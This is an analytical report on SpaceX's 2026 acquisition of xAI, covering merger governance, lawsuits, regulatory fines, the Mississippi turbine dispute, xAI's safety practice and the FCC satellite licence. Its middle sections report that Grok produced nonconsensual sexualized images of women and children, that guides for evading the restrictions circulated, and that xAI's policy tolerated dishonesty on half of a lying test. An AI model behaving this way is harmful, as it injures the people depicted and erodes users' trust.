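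xAI was a Nevada corporation, and Nevada's law is also favorable to managers. Directors there are generally liable only for intentional misconduct, fraud or knowingly breaking the law. A controlling shareholder's main duty is not to pressure directors into a breach that brings the controller a special benefit. The D&O Diary suggests that using the two Nevada K2 companies for the merger could have reduced Musk's legal exposure. This probably overstates their importance. The law of a company's home state normally governs its directors' duties, so SpaceX's shareholders would still sue under Texas law.

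Musk also avoided many procedures by merging the companies before SpaceX went public. The D&O Diary cites the Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine, who argued that a merger of two public companies under Musk would ordinarily involve independent committees, outside advisers, fairness opinions, a shareholder vote and detailed disclosure, and would probably lead to a lawsuit.

### What the SolarCity case decided

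Tesla's purchase of SolarCity in 2016 is the closest precedent. SolarCity, which installed solar panels, was losing money. Musk was its chairman, his cousins had founded it, and he owned about 22% of each company. Tesla paid $2.6 billion in stock, according to Axios' *SpaceX deal for xAI puts Elon Musk to the test* (2026). The Race to the Bottom's *SpaceX & xAI* recounts that Tesla shareholders sued, alleging that Musk had pushed Tesla's board into bailing out his investment.

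Tesla's other directors settled for $60 million in 2020, without admitting wrongdoing. Musk went to trial and won. In 2022 a Delaware judge assumed that he controlled Tesla and applied the entire fairness test. The judge criticized Musk for being too involved in the negotiations and the board for not forming an independent committee, but found that Tesla had paid a fair price. Delaware's Supreme Court upheld the ruling in 2023.

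The case shows that a controller can win even with a flawed process, if the price is good enough. But Musk had much better evidence in that case than SpaceX has disclosed for the xAI merger. Both companies were listed, so the judge could consult their share prices. Tesla's own bank gave a fairness opinion, and a large majority of the shareholders without a conflict voted for the deal.

As evidence of xAI's value, Musk could cite the $19.4 billion that investors had just paid for its Series E stock. He would find it harder to show that anyone had bargained on behalf of SpaceX's other shareholders. A Texas court would not have to follow the Delaware ruling, and might never decide whether the merger was fair.

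### Critics and defenders

Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about the merger on 9 June 2026. Warren (2026) argued that being on both sides had allowed Musk to inflate xAI's value and carry the inflated value into the public offering. She accused him of "unilaterally deciding the value of his own transaction". "Unilaterally" is too strong, because the two boards formally made that decision, but there is little evidence that either board resisted him.

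Electrek called the merger a bailout of xAI and suggested that its more likely purpose was to give xAI's investors a way to sell their shares. "Bailout" is an exaggeration, because xAI was not close to default. The second point is stronger, because xAI's investors exchanged stock that was hard to sell for stock in a company about to go public, without having to wait for xAI to become profitable.

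SOC Investment Group, which advises union-affiliated pension funds and owned no SpaceX stock, wrote to the SEC twice. In May it asked the agency to examine the independence of SpaceX's auditor and the accounting for deals with xAI and Tesla, according to Accounting Today's *SpaceX financials flagged as concern to SEC*. Its second letter, on 16 June, concerned omissions from the prospectus. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026) reported that SpaceX had mentioned neither the departure of most of xAI's co-founders between February and late March nor Musk's statement in March that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up".

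SOC argued that these events might have called for impairment testing, in which a company checks whether its assets are still worth the amounts in its accounts. This part of the complaint is fairly weak. The accounting for the merger kept the $250 billion price off SpaceX's books. At the end of March the AI segment had $11.2 billion of goodwill, most of it probably from the purchase of Twitter. A write-off of all the goodwill would have equaled less than 5% of the merger price.

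The omissions are a better reason for concern, because a buyer of SpaceX shares would want to know that most of the founders of its AI business had just left, even if their departure did not affect the accounts. SpaceX did warn in general terms that it was changing personnel and reorganizing its AI work.

Investors on both sides of the merger made money, at least on paper, since the expected offering price was well above both the merger price and the December target. These gains don't show that the exchange was fair, because SpaceX's shares might have risen more without xAI. Ali Javaheri, an analyst at PitchBook, told Axios that combining launch, internet service and computing made SpaceX more than a rocket company. But another person told Axios that investors would have been "super stoked" about a "clean" SpaceX offering and were warier of one that combined several companies.

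xAI's lenders also benefited. Its 12.5% bonds were trading at 107 cents on the dollar before the merger and rose afterward, according to The Star's *The sale of xAI comes with tax, financial and legal benefits* (2026). SpaceX paid about $1.2 billion in penalties to repay most of X's and xAI's debts early. This was reasonable for the combined company, since the new loan's lower rate would save roughly $1 billion a year.

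The merger also put SpaceX in technical default on its credit line, because its new subsidiaries owed more than the agreement allowed. SpaceX had borrowed nothing on the credit line, and its banks waived the default a month later. The default did little harm, but it suggests that the companies closed the deal before sorting out all its consequences.

Few investors objected in public. Ross Gerber, an investor in several of Musk's companies, told the Journal that people who dislike how Musk operates can leave. Leaving is harder in a private company, where shareholders may be unable to sell when they want to. They may also keep quiet because they hope to invest in Musk's next company, so their silence is only modest evidence that they thought the terms were fair.

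### Lawsuits and official inquiries

No shareholder appears to have sued over the merger by December 2026. SpaceX's prospectus describes lawsuits over patents, privacy, copyright, Grok's images and xAI's gas turbines, but none over the terms of the merger.

Usvyatsky and McKenna (2026) found in *Post-mortem* that the SEC made 56 comments in its first letter on the prospectus, compared with an average of 22 in a recent sample of 50 offerings. The main topics they list include user numbers, shareholders' rights, taxes and whether SpaceX should say more about its AI business, but not the approval of the merger. The SEC reviews whether companies tell investors enough, and it doesn't rule on whether a merger price is fair. Warren had asked the SEC to delay the offering, but SpaceX listed on 12 June, three days after her letter.

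Anyone who sues now may face further obstacles. When SpaceX listed, it adopted rules that require shareholders to take disputes to the Texas Business Court or private arbitration and forbid class actions, in which many investors sue together. Lawyers interviewed for Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily* expected challenges to these untested rules. It is unclear whether the rules would apply to a claim about a merger that closed four months before the listing.

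## The legal claims and safety problems SpaceX took on with xAI

SpaceX took on many lawsuits and investigations when it bought xAI. The most serious were about sexualized images that Grok had made of women and children. The European Commission opened an investigation into the images on 26 January 2026, five days before the companies signed their contract. French investigators searched X's Paris offices the day after the deal closed.

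SpaceX also inherited a dispute over the gas turbines that power one of xAI's data centers. The few assurances xAI gave in the merger contract expired at closing, so SpaceX has little basis for asking xAI's former owners to share the cost.

### How Grok came to make the images

xAI gave Grok the ability to make images in August 2024. Users of X could later give it a photo of a real person with an instruction such as "put her in a bikini", and Grok would post the altered picture publicly as a reply. The person in the photo had no say. Websites and apps that "nudify" photos had existed for years, but people had to go looking for them. Grok worked inside a social network with hundreds of millions of users, and each public reply showed others what it would do.

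The first reports of such requests came in May 2025, and by late December they had become a trend. Most targeted women and girls. Some users asked for sexual poses, or for blood and bruises.

Grok had caused an earlier scandal in July 2025, when it posted antisemitic comments and praised Hitler. xAI apologized and blamed a faulty update.

### How many images there were

Reuters counted public requests to Grok for ten minutes on 2 January 2026 and found 102 attempts to put women in bikinis, or about 600 an hour. Bloomberg reported an analysis of the 24 hours from 5 January that found 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudified images an hour, or about 160,000 in the day. The second rate is about 11 times the first, partly because it includes more kinds of image. News coverage may also have drawn more people to the feature between the two counts.

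The number of images of children is harder to estimate. Another analysis covered 20,000 images that Grok made between 25 December and 1 January. About 2% showed people who looked 18 or younger, and 30 of those showed "young or very young" women or girls in bikinis or transparent clothes.

Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images Grok made at "at least" 23,000. The figure comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which found about 100 sexualized images of children in a sample of 20,000 images and scaled that up to the 4.6 million Grok had made on X over 11 days. Because the sample contained so few cases, chance alone could put the true number anywhere between about 19,000 and 28,000, so "at least" is too strong. The figure is also for sexualized images of children, and not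 all such images meet the legal definition of child abuse material.

Wired reported that Grok's website and app were producing far more explicit material than its replies on X. AI Forensics, a nonprofit in Paris, examined 800 items recovered from the website and app and judged that almost 10% showed very young-looking people in sexual activity. Researchers could examine only the items they were able to recover, so the percentage may not apply to Grok's output as a whole.

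All these estimates depend on people or software guessing ages from pictures. Even the lower ones indicate a serious failure. xAI could produce a better count from its own records, but it does not appear to have published one.

### What xAI changed

On 9 January X stopped Grok's public account from making images for people without a paid subscription. Everyone could still alter photos with X's "Edit image" feature or on Grok's website and app. On 14 January xAI announced that X users could no longer use Grok to put real people in revealing clothing, but CBS News reported on 26 January that they still could. By 19 March xAI had limited Imagine, the image tool on Grok's website and app, to paying subscribers.

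The subscription rule probably reduced misuse, since fewer people had access and they had given payment details, but misuse continued. In June, Wired found dozens of nonconsensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Guides to getting around the restrictions were circulating openly.

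X said that it removed illegal content and suspended the accounts responsible, and that people who asked Grok for such content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it. Musk wrote on 14 January that he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors made by Grok. His statement addressed only part of the criticism, because many of the images showed people in swimwear or transparent clothing. xAI replied to journalists' questions with the automatic message "Legacy Media Lies".

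Indonesia blocked Grok from 10 January to 1 February, Malaysia from 11 to 23 January, and the Philippines from 16 to 21 January. Malaysia and the Philippines restored access after X or xAI added safeguards or promised to. The blocks led to these concessions within two weeks, while most of the formal investigations were still open months later.

### The lawsuits and investigations

The table gives the latest known position of the main proceedings over Grok.

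| Proceeding | Began | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Ashley St. Clair's suit, New York | 15 January 2026 | No judgment known |
| US class actions over nonconsensual images | January 2026 | Active in June |
| Suit by three Tennessee teenagers, California | 16 March 2026 | No judgment known |
| City of Baltimore's consumer-protection suit | 25 March 2026 | No judgment known |
| British MP Jess Asato's privacy suit | 3 June 2026 | No judgment known |
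| California attorney general's investigation | 14 January 2026 | No outcome known |
| US Federal Trade Commission's chatbot inquiry | September 2025 | No outcome known |
| European Commission's investigation | 26 January 2026 | Undecided on 3 December |
| Irish Data Protection Commission's inquiry | February 2026 | Open in June, no decision known |
| Investigation by Ofcom, the British online-safety regulator | 12 January 2026 | No decision known |
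| British data-protection investigation | 3 February 2026 | No decision known |
| Paris prosecutors' investigation | Before February 2026 | Open in April |

St. Clair is the mother of one of Musk's children. Grok users had made sexualized pictures from her photos, including one taken when she was a child. The Tennessee teenagers want damages and a court order banning Grok from making such images. Attorneys general from 35 US states also wrote to xAI in January to demand that it stop letting people create sexual deepfakes.

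In a separate inquiry, the Federal Trade Commission asked several companies how they had tested the safety of chatbots that act as companions to children and teenagers. It has not accused xAI of breaking the law.

The American lawsuits may depend largely on who counts as the author of an image. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects websites from liability for what their users post, and SpaceX lists it among the protections it relies on. X's statement also blames the users. But a user who typed "put her in a bikini" supplied only a photo and a sentence. Grok made the picture and its account published it, so xAI looks more like an author than the host of someone else's post. Some plaintiffs argue that Grok is a defective product and that xAI should have designed it with better safeguards. If courts accept that argument, xAI could be liable even for images that nobody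 posted.

Canada's privacy commissioner found in June that Grok's image tools had violated the country's privacy law. Irish police had 244 investigations open by March, about half of them involving child sexual abuse material.

The French case began with allegations about X's algorithms and data, then grew to include Holocaust denial and sexual deepfakes. Musk did not attend a hearing on 20 April, and prosecutors said they could continue without him. Le Monde reported in March that prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the deepfake controversy to raise X's value. The controversy can hardly have raised the price SpaceX paid, because SpaceX used a share price that xAI had agreed with investors on 19 December, before the scandal drew wide attention.

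The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle, who has studied the company's legal structure, found that X's three annual risk reports never mentioned Grok and that one rated the spread of child abuse material on X as a "low risk item". Vergnolle concludes that X had to assess Grok because it is either part of X or closely enough related to it. This is a reasonable reading, since Grok's account was posting the images on X itself, but the Commission has not yet ruled on it.

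An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in early December 2026. It gives regulators a more direct rule for future cases but is unlikely to help them punish what Grok did in January.

### What SpaceX told investors

SpaceX acknowledged the investigations and class actions in its June prospectus. It also warned that two Grok features, a "Spicy" mode for images and an "Unhinged" mode for voice, carried "heightened risks", including explicit content and "potential nonconsensual or exploitative imagery". They might lead to lawsuits, drive away advertisers or limit where SpaceX could sell Grok. Apple and Google could also remove the apps from their stores.

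This is an unusually direct admission that some of the legal risk comes from features xAI chose to offer. SpaceX explained the modes as a way to give users more flexibility and control. xAI could remove them, but looser limits are one way it distinguishes Grok from other chatbots.

Clubic reported that SpaceX had put the legal risks related to Grok at more than €460 million, about $525 million at September's exchange rate. It is unclear whether SpaceX had set this money aside. Under American accounting rules, a company records a cost when it will probably lose a case and can estimate the amount. If a loss is only reasonably possible, the company describes it in the notes to its accounts without reducing its profit. The $525 million would be about 16% of the AI segment's 2025 revenue and less than 3% of SpaceX's.

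### How a claim against xAI can reach SpaceX

SpaceX kept xAI's business in a separate company, X.AI Holdings LLC. People with a claim against a subsidiary can normally collect only from that subsidiary. If a court ordered a subsidiary with $6 billion to pay $10 billion, the subsidiary might go bankrupt and the parent would lose its investment, but the plaintiffs normally could not collect the other $4 billion from the parent.

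That protection has limits. A parent company can give it up by contract, as SpaceX did in part when it or one of its subsidiaries guaranteed xAI's equipment leases. A parent is also responsible for its own conduct. If SpaceX's managers decided which safeguards Grok should have, victims could sue SpaceX for those decisions, and their case would be easier to argue the more closely SpaceX runs xAI. Courts can also disregard the separation between two companies, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil, but they rarely do so unless there was fraud or the owner never treated the subsidiary as a real company.

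SpaceX might choose to pay a fine against X.AI Holdings even where the law did not require it to, because letting that company fail would mean losing Grok, X and the data centers. Any payment would also reduce the group's profit, whichever company made it.

Governments can also act against a company's parent or sister company. In August 2024 Brazil's Supreme Court froze Starlink's bank accounts and other financial assets in the country because of alleged violations by X. SpaceX did not own X then, and Musk was the only connection between them. SpaceX warned in the prospectus that something similar could happen again. A court could more easily justify such an order now that SpaceX owns X.

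### Which revenue regulators may count

Fines under the Digital Services Act can reach 6% of a provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year. The Commission could impose up to $192 million if it counted only the AI segment's 2025 revenue of $3.2 billion, or about $1.12 billion if it counted all of SpaceX's $18.7 billion. The table shows the same calculation for two other laws.

| Law | Maximum share of revenue | On the AI segment's revenue | On all of SpaceX's revenue |
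|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | 6% | $192 million | $1.12 billion |
| EU data-protection law (GDPR) | 4% | $128 million | $750 million |
| UK Online Safety Act | 10% | $320 million | $1.87 billion |

The law is clearest on data protection fines. The EU's highest court has ruled that the maximum fine depends on the turnover of the whole economic unit, including a parent that controls the company at fault. The Irish regulator could therefore base the maximum on SpaceX's total turnover. The British maximum depends on "qualifying" revenue, a narrower measure that may exclude revenue from rockets and Starlink.

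The Digital Services Act is less clear, because it refers to the turnover of the "provider" without saying whether that includes a parent company's. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that the Commission was considering whether to count SpaceX's revenue in a case against X, on the grounds that Musk controlled both companies. The merger makes that argument much stronger, since SpaceX now owns X. SpaceX could reply that it did not own X in 2025, but a decision in 2027 would use revenue from 2026, when SpaceX owned X for 11 months. The delay may therefore have raised the possible fine.

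These are upper limits, and the Commission has stayed well below them so far. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million ($137 million), about an eighth of the higher limit in the table, for misleading users with its blue checkmarks and for other breaches unrelated to Grok. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's proposals for fixing those problems, according to Lecourrier.vn's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026).

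X is still challenging the fine in court. The US Justice Department applied in September to support the challenge (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). Its support does not bind the European judges, but it makes another large fine politically harder to impose. A fine of $1.12 billion would hurt SpaceX without endangering it, as the AI segment spent more than that every month in 2025. An order to change or withdraw Grok in Europe might cost SpaceX more in the long run.

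### The gas turbines in Mississippi

xAI's power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, supplies the Colossus II data center. In April 2026 the civil-rights organization NAACP and its Mississippi branch sued xAI and a subsidiary, MZX Tech, under the Clean Air Act. They allege that the companies installed gas turbines there between August and December 2025 without the permits they needed. By April the plant had at least 27 turbines with a capacity of 495 megawatts, according to the complaint.

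The NAACP says these turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides, a main cause of smog, each year (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). The plant is near homes, schools and churches. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* gives a much higher alleged figure, over 5,000 tons a year, along with 47 tons of formaldehyde, which causes cancer.

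The number of turbines may explain part of the difference. Reuters found in July that 59 turbines lacked federal air permits. At the complaint's rate of about 63 tons each, they would emit roughly 3,700 tons. Larger turbines or different assumptions about running time could explain the rest.

xAI's defense relies on advice from Mississippi's environmental regulator. In July 2025 the regulator told the company that the turbines needed no permits, because they sat on trailers, which made them mobile, and each would stay for less than a year. Judge Debra Brown rejected this on 30 October 2026. She accepted that the regulator had told xAI its position but ruled that the court did not have to follow it, and that under the applicable federal rules the plant was not a mobile source. She has not decided whether xAI broke the law, but the ruling removed one of its main defenses.

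SpaceX said in its June prospectus that it had obtained the required permits for Southaven. That statement is consistent with Reuters's finding if the permits covered only some of the turbines. Permits issued in 2026 would not necessarily excuse xAI for running turbines without them earlier.

The NAACP is asking for penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. For the first five months of 2026, the total could reach $19 million if the court finds a single continuing violation, or $507 million if it counts each of the 27 turbines as a separate violation. Judges usually impose less than the maximum, and they consider whether a company tried in good faith to comply, so the regulator's advice may still help xAI.

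An order to shut down the turbines would matter more than the penalties. At 1.9 kilowatts per chip, the turbines' 495 megawatts could run about 260,000 AI chips, not counting power for cooling. SpaceX told investors that its data centers need this power and that losing it would harm the AI business. Pollution controls, which the NAACP is also seeking, would be a less drastic remedy.

The US government has taken xAI's side. In June the Justice Department asked to join the case as a plaintiff and then dismiss it, arguing that the NAACP could not continue over the government's objection (Law360, *DOJ Wants NAACP's Air Permit Suit Against XAI Tossed*). In October Judge Brown let the department join but ruled that it could not end the case on its own (The Dispute Index, *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit*, 2026). The department then filed a claim against the NAACP, asking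 the court to declare that it has that power (Moltzen, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*, 2026). In early December it remained unclear whether the government would succeed.

### xAI's safety practice

Internal documents that the Washington Post obtained suggest that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. Vergnolle contrasts this with the chatbot's 83.5 million monthly users late that year. Other employees may have worked on safety, but a team that small could hardly have both tested every new image feature and dealt with the abuse that followed. Plaintiffs allege that xAI ignored standard safeguards and trained Grok on child abuse images, but they have yet to prove either claim in court.

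SpaceX says it safeguards its platforms with automatic filters, human review, age controls, and labels or watermarks on some of its AI's output. This is the fullest reply it has given investors about the criticism, but it does not show how well the safeguards work. A more useful reply would include the share of forbidden requests that Grok refuses and the number of illegal images that get through.

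xAI's main safety policy dates from before the merger. Its *Risk Management Framework*, published in August 2025, dealt with helping people make biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. One condition for releasing a model was that it should answer fewer than 1 in 20 forbidden questions about such dangers. Another allowed a model to be dishonest in up to half the cases on a test of whether it lies under pressure, which is a very weak standard. The policy was not designed to prevent sexualized images, so xAI could have followed it fully and still had the scandal.

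The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI and once received money from Musk, gave xAI a D for safety in December 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+. The grades depend partly on what companies disclose, so a secretive company may score worse than its practices deserve. But xAI's low grade seems fair given what happened in January 2026.

It is unclear how much safety testing xAI has published since February 2026. A California law that took effect in January requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents. SpaceX says in its prospectus that the law could create new obligations. The law mainly covers catastrophic risks, and its maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is tiny compared with xAI's budget.

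### Grok in the military and SpaceX's government contracts

The Pentagon gave xAI a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, within a week of Grok's antisemitic posts. Three rival AI companies got similar contracts. In January 2026, at the height of the image scandal, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that Grok would operate on the Pentagon's networks. Neither scandal seems to have done much to deter the government, xAI's most important customer.

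xAI has since told a federal appeals court that the military relies on Grok for targeting, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026), a small website that follows the case. xAI was trying to pause the turbine lawsuit, so it had a reason to emphasize Grok's military importance. It is unclear what Grok does in targeting or how much human review its answers get. If the claim is accurate, Grok's errors could have far worse consequences there than on X, and the safety tests xAI has published say little about such use.

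SpaceX has much more government business to lose than xAI had on its own. About a fifth of the group's 2025 revenue, or roughly $3.7 billion, came from US federal agencies, which is more than the AI segment's entire revenue. SpaceX now lists AI products alongside launches and satellites as things it sells to these agencies. It warns that breaking procurement rules can lead to fines, canceled contracts or debarment, a ban on new government contracts. Agencies can extend a ban from one company to its affiliates, so misconduct at xAI could in principle prevent SpaceX from winning new government launch contracts.

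Debarment is unlikely because the government would struggle to replace SpaceX's rockets. A narrower penalty, such as canceling a contract for Grok, would be easier to impose. The larger risk may be political. The Justice Department has backed Musk's companies in Mississippi and Europe, but SpaceX warns that its relations with federal agencies could change with control of Congress or the presidency.

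## SpaceX's license application, satellite design and rocket, January to December 2026

On 30 January 2026, the day before it signed the contract to buy xAI, SpaceX asked the FCC for permission to launch up to a million data-center satellites. The FCC approved the plan, with conditions, on 25 November. By early December SpaceX had a satellite design called AI1 and a rocket that was still making test flights, but it had apparently not launched any data-center satellites.

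### What SpaceX asked for

The FCC dates the application to 30 January, though some news reports give 2 February, the day of the merger. The file number includes an earlier date, 8 January, which suggests SpaceX started the paperwork about three weeks before filing. So the satellite plan was probably not a last-minute addition to the merger announcement.

The FCC regulates satellites because they use radio. It assigns frequencies so that operators do not interfere with one another. SpaceX's data centers would exchange data by laser with one another and with Starlink satellites, which would relay it to the ground. SpaceX wanted radio only as a backup, to track and command a satellite whose laser links had failed.

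The application covered orbits at altitudes between 500 and 2,000 kilometers. In March, SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) gave an example of how the company might arrange the satellites.

| Altitude | Type of orbit | Satellites |
|---|---|---|
| 686–718 km | Tilted 30 degrees from the equator | 249,750 |
| 707–744 km | Sun-synchronous | 244,882 |
| 946–978 km | Tilted 30 degrees from the equator | 249,750 |
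| 967–1,002 km | Sun-synchronous | 253,858 |
| Total | | 998,240 |

Each sun-synchronous group would have 22 rings of satellites, stacked less than 2 kilometers apart. Each ring would contain more than 11,000 satellites, spaced about 4 kilometers apart.

SpaceX also asked for four exemptions from FCC rules. Three were exemptions from the joint review of rival applications for the same frequencies, the deadlines for launching its satellites, and the bond that operators forfeit if they miss those deadlines. These rules discourage companies from claiming frequencies they may never use. SpaceX argued that the rules were unnecessary in its case because it would accept interference from other operators and claim no priority over them. The fourth exemption concerned details on a standard form.

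Amazon, which is building a rival to Starlink, asked the FCC to reject the application, arguing that the plan was both speculative and bad for competition. SpaceX called this a contradiction, but both could be true, because a company can discourage rivals by claiming orbits for satellites it never launches. SpaceX's better argument was that Amazon had, by SpaceX's count, launched 180 of the 3,236 satellites in its own license and was asking for more time. On 11 March, while SpaceX's application was still under review, FCC chairman Brendan Carr publicly criticized Amazon for the same delays.

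### How bright the satellites would be

Astronomers measure brightness in magnitudes, with higher numbers for fainter objects. The faintest stars that most people can see without a telescope are around magnitude 6. SpaceX aims to keep its satellites fainter than magnitude 7, a threshold that the International Astronomical Union and other astronomical organizations recommend. It plans to shade or tilt the satellites' reflective parts and to limit the number of separate orbits.

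Meeting this goal would matter to people looking at the night sky. If the satellites in SpaceX's example were spread evenly around the Earth, nearly 60,000 would be above the horizon at any moment. Many would be in the Earth's shadow in the middle of the night, but most would be in sunlight at dusk and dawn. A person under a very dark sky can see a few thousand stars, and satellites two magnitudes brighter than planned could easily outnumber them around dusk.

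Large telescopes would have problems even if SpaceX succeeded. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile can detect objects of about magnitude 24 in a single exposure. A magnitude 7 satellite is about 6 million times brighter than that, so it would leave a streak across the image.

The satellites' size makes the goal harder to reach. By Marcy's estimate, a 120-kilowatt satellite such as AI1 would need about 360 square meters of solar panels, more than three times the area on a current Starlink satellite. The American Astronomical Society also objects that satellites in higher orbits could stay bright longer, according to GeekRadar's *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit* (2026).

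The society is also worried about infrared telescopes, which would detect the heat from the satellites' computers. SpaceX acknowledged that no widely accepted standard exists for this and promised to develop one with the National Science Foundation. NASA was concerned that the laser links could interfere with sensitive instruments on other spacecraft, and SpaceX promised to coordinate with the agency to prevent this.

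These answers are hard to enforce. SpaceX told the FCC that the agency had no jurisdiction over satellite brightness, and the FCC agreed that effects on astronomy were outside its authority. Smith (2026), in *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*, quotes the astronomers' reply that no other licensing agency can take their concerns into account. SpaceX has worked with astronomers on Starlink, but it could miss the magnitude 7 goal without violating its license.

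### Collisions and dead satellites

SpaceX calculated that its constellation would occupy 0.005% of the space between altitudes of 500 and 2,000 kilometers, counting a tube one kilometer wide around each orbit. The arithmetic is right. If the calculation includes only the altitudes in the March example, the share rises to about 0.07%.

But neither percentage is a good measure of collision risk. Roads also cover little of the land, yet cars collide where roads cross. SpaceX's 30-degree orbits would cross one another, with satellites passing at up to about 7 kilometers a second. The satellites can pass safely as long as each one keeps to its planned position, so the main danger is from satellites that stop working.

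In March, SpaceX had more than 10,000 working satellites and only one dead one in orbit. At that rate, a million satellites would leave about 100 dead ones. But this excellent record is partly due to Starlink's low orbits. At 550 kilometers, the thin air drags a dead satellite down within a few years. At 800 kilometers that can take centuries, although large solar panels would increase the drag and shorten the time. If 1% of a million satellites failed at the higher altitudes and stayed there, SpaceX would have about 10,000 dead satellites in orbit, roughly as many as it had working in March.

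SpaceX accused Amazon and the satellite operator Viasat of assuming unreasonably high failure rates, but in its reply it did not give a rate of its own for the new satellites. It said it would test them at low altitudes before raising them, give them enough fuel for disposal and keep publishing their predicted positions about once an hour. The low-altitude tests should catch early defects but would help less with satellites that fail after several years.

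Amazon also warned that a "wall of satellites" would block other companies' launches. SpaceX replied that it had launched more than 10,000 Starlink satellites without significant trouble, and that rockets could pass through gaps between the orbits. Its launch record is weaker evidence for a constellation a hundred times as large than for one of the current size. Smith reports that the Secure World Foundation, which studies the safe use of space, called the new applications a "qualitative shift in the scale" of satellite constellations.

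### Burning up in the atmosphere

A million satellites that each lasted five years would produce 200,000 dead satellites a year, or about 550 a day. SpaceX's figures for AI1 imply that each satellite weighs about 1.7 tons, so about 340,000 tons would burn up each year if all the dead satellites returned to Earth. That is about 34 times the amount in the upper-atmosphere simulation that van Berkel cited.

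SpaceX pointed to two European Space Agency studies that found the effect of satellites burning up in the atmosphere negligible compared with other human activities. The FCC relied on those studies when it licensed 7,500 Starlink satellites in 2022, and a federal appeals court upheld that decision. But the new constellation would have a million satellites, more than 130 times as many, and the court ruled only on whether the FCC had acted reasonably.

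SpaceX also cited a 2022 government report, which found that rocket launches reduced the ozone layer by much less than 0.1%. Fewer than 200 orbital launches took place worldwide that year, while Musk's plan needs thousands of Starship flights.

SpaceX offered to start with far fewer satellites than the license allowed, measure the effects and adjust before expanding. This is sensible because scientists know little about how metals from burning satellites affect the atmosphere. The proposal would protect the atmosphere better if someone other than SpaceX could decide when to stop.

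Some objectors wanted the FCC to conduct an environmental review first. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the effects of their major decisions, but exempts decisions whose effects fall entirely outside the United States. SpaceX argued that this exemption covers satellites in orbit. The argument is weak for satellites that burn up, because some of the pollution would enter the air above the United States. It is also hard to reconcile with SpaceX's claim, in the same document, that the FCC should approve the plan because it would reduce pollution and save water on Earth.

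SpaceX's fallback argument was stronger. FCC rules already exclude satellite licenses from individual environmental review unless an objector shows extraordinary circumstances, and the courts had accepted this for Starlink. SpaceX also noted that the Federal Aviation Administration reviews the effects of launches. The FCC again declined to act, saying environmental effects were outside its jurisdiction. Grossman (2026), in *FCC Approves One Million Musk Satellites*, cites a Washington Post report that the environmental law group Earthjustice accused the FCC of failing to consider those effects.

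### What the FCC approved

The FCC announced its decision ten months after SpaceX applied. The approval was partial, although headlines referred to a million satellites. It allows six altitude bands, but the FCC accepted SpaceX's plan for avoiding debris only in the two below 600 kilometers. According to GeekRadar, SpaceX must apply to change its license and submit a final debris plan before using the other four, which start at 686 kilometers or higher.

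All 998,240 satellites in SpaceX's March example would have flown in those higher bands. SpaceX could put some of them lower, but it needs another FCC decision before it can build the constellation it described in March.

The FCC also postponed a decision on how SpaceX may dispose of the higher satellites. Operators normally have to bring satellites in these orbits back into the atmosphere within five years of the end of their mission. SpaceX wants the option of moving some to disposal orbits around the Earth or sending them into orbit around the Sun. Either would reduce the pollution from satellites burning up, but disposal orbits would leave more objects circling the Earth, and reaching solar orbit would take much more fuel.

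The FCC did not grant SpaceX's request for an exemption from launch deadlines, but it set generous ones. The last two columns of the table assume that each satellite provides 120 kilowatts and weighs 1.7 tons, each Starship carries 100 tons, and no satellite needs replacing.

| Deadline | Satellites in operation | Total power | Starship flights needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 November 2033 | 1 | 120 kilowatts | 1 |
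| 25 November 2035 | 100,000 | 12 gigawatts | 1,700 |
| 25 November 2038 | 500,000 | 60 gigawatts | 8,600 |
| 25 November 2040 | 1,000,000 | 120 gigawatts | 17,100 |

SpaceX has seven years to launch one satellite, whereas Amazon had to launch half of its satellites within six. The later deadlines are much more demanding. If SpaceX only just met the 2038 deadline, it would then have to launch 250,000 satellites a year, which would take about 12 Starship flights a day. Those launches would add 30 gigawatts a year, less than a third of the rate in Musk's merger memo. By the final deadline, SpaceX would also be replacing satellites launched before late 2035.

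SpaceX may not intend to launch all one million satellites. According to Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* (2026), the authorization does not specify whether it has to. A company that misses a deadline can ask for an extension, as Amazon did.

The FCC also requires reports every January and July on how many satellites are in orbit, how many have re-entered and how often operators had to respond to a close approach. These reports should eventually provide better evidence about collision risk than either side had in 2026.

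The first satellites will probably fly below 600 kilometers, where SpaceX already has an accepted debris plan. That would put them just below some Canadian satellites, according to *FCC clears SpaceX Starmind data centre satellites to fly* (Boucher, 2026). Canada's three RADARSAT satellites, which use radar to monitor ice, ships and farmland, are in a similar orbit at about 600 kilometers.

### AI1 and Starmind

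Starmind is SpaceX's name for the whole constellation, and AI1 is its first satellite model. The application originally used the name "SpaceX Orbital Data Center system".

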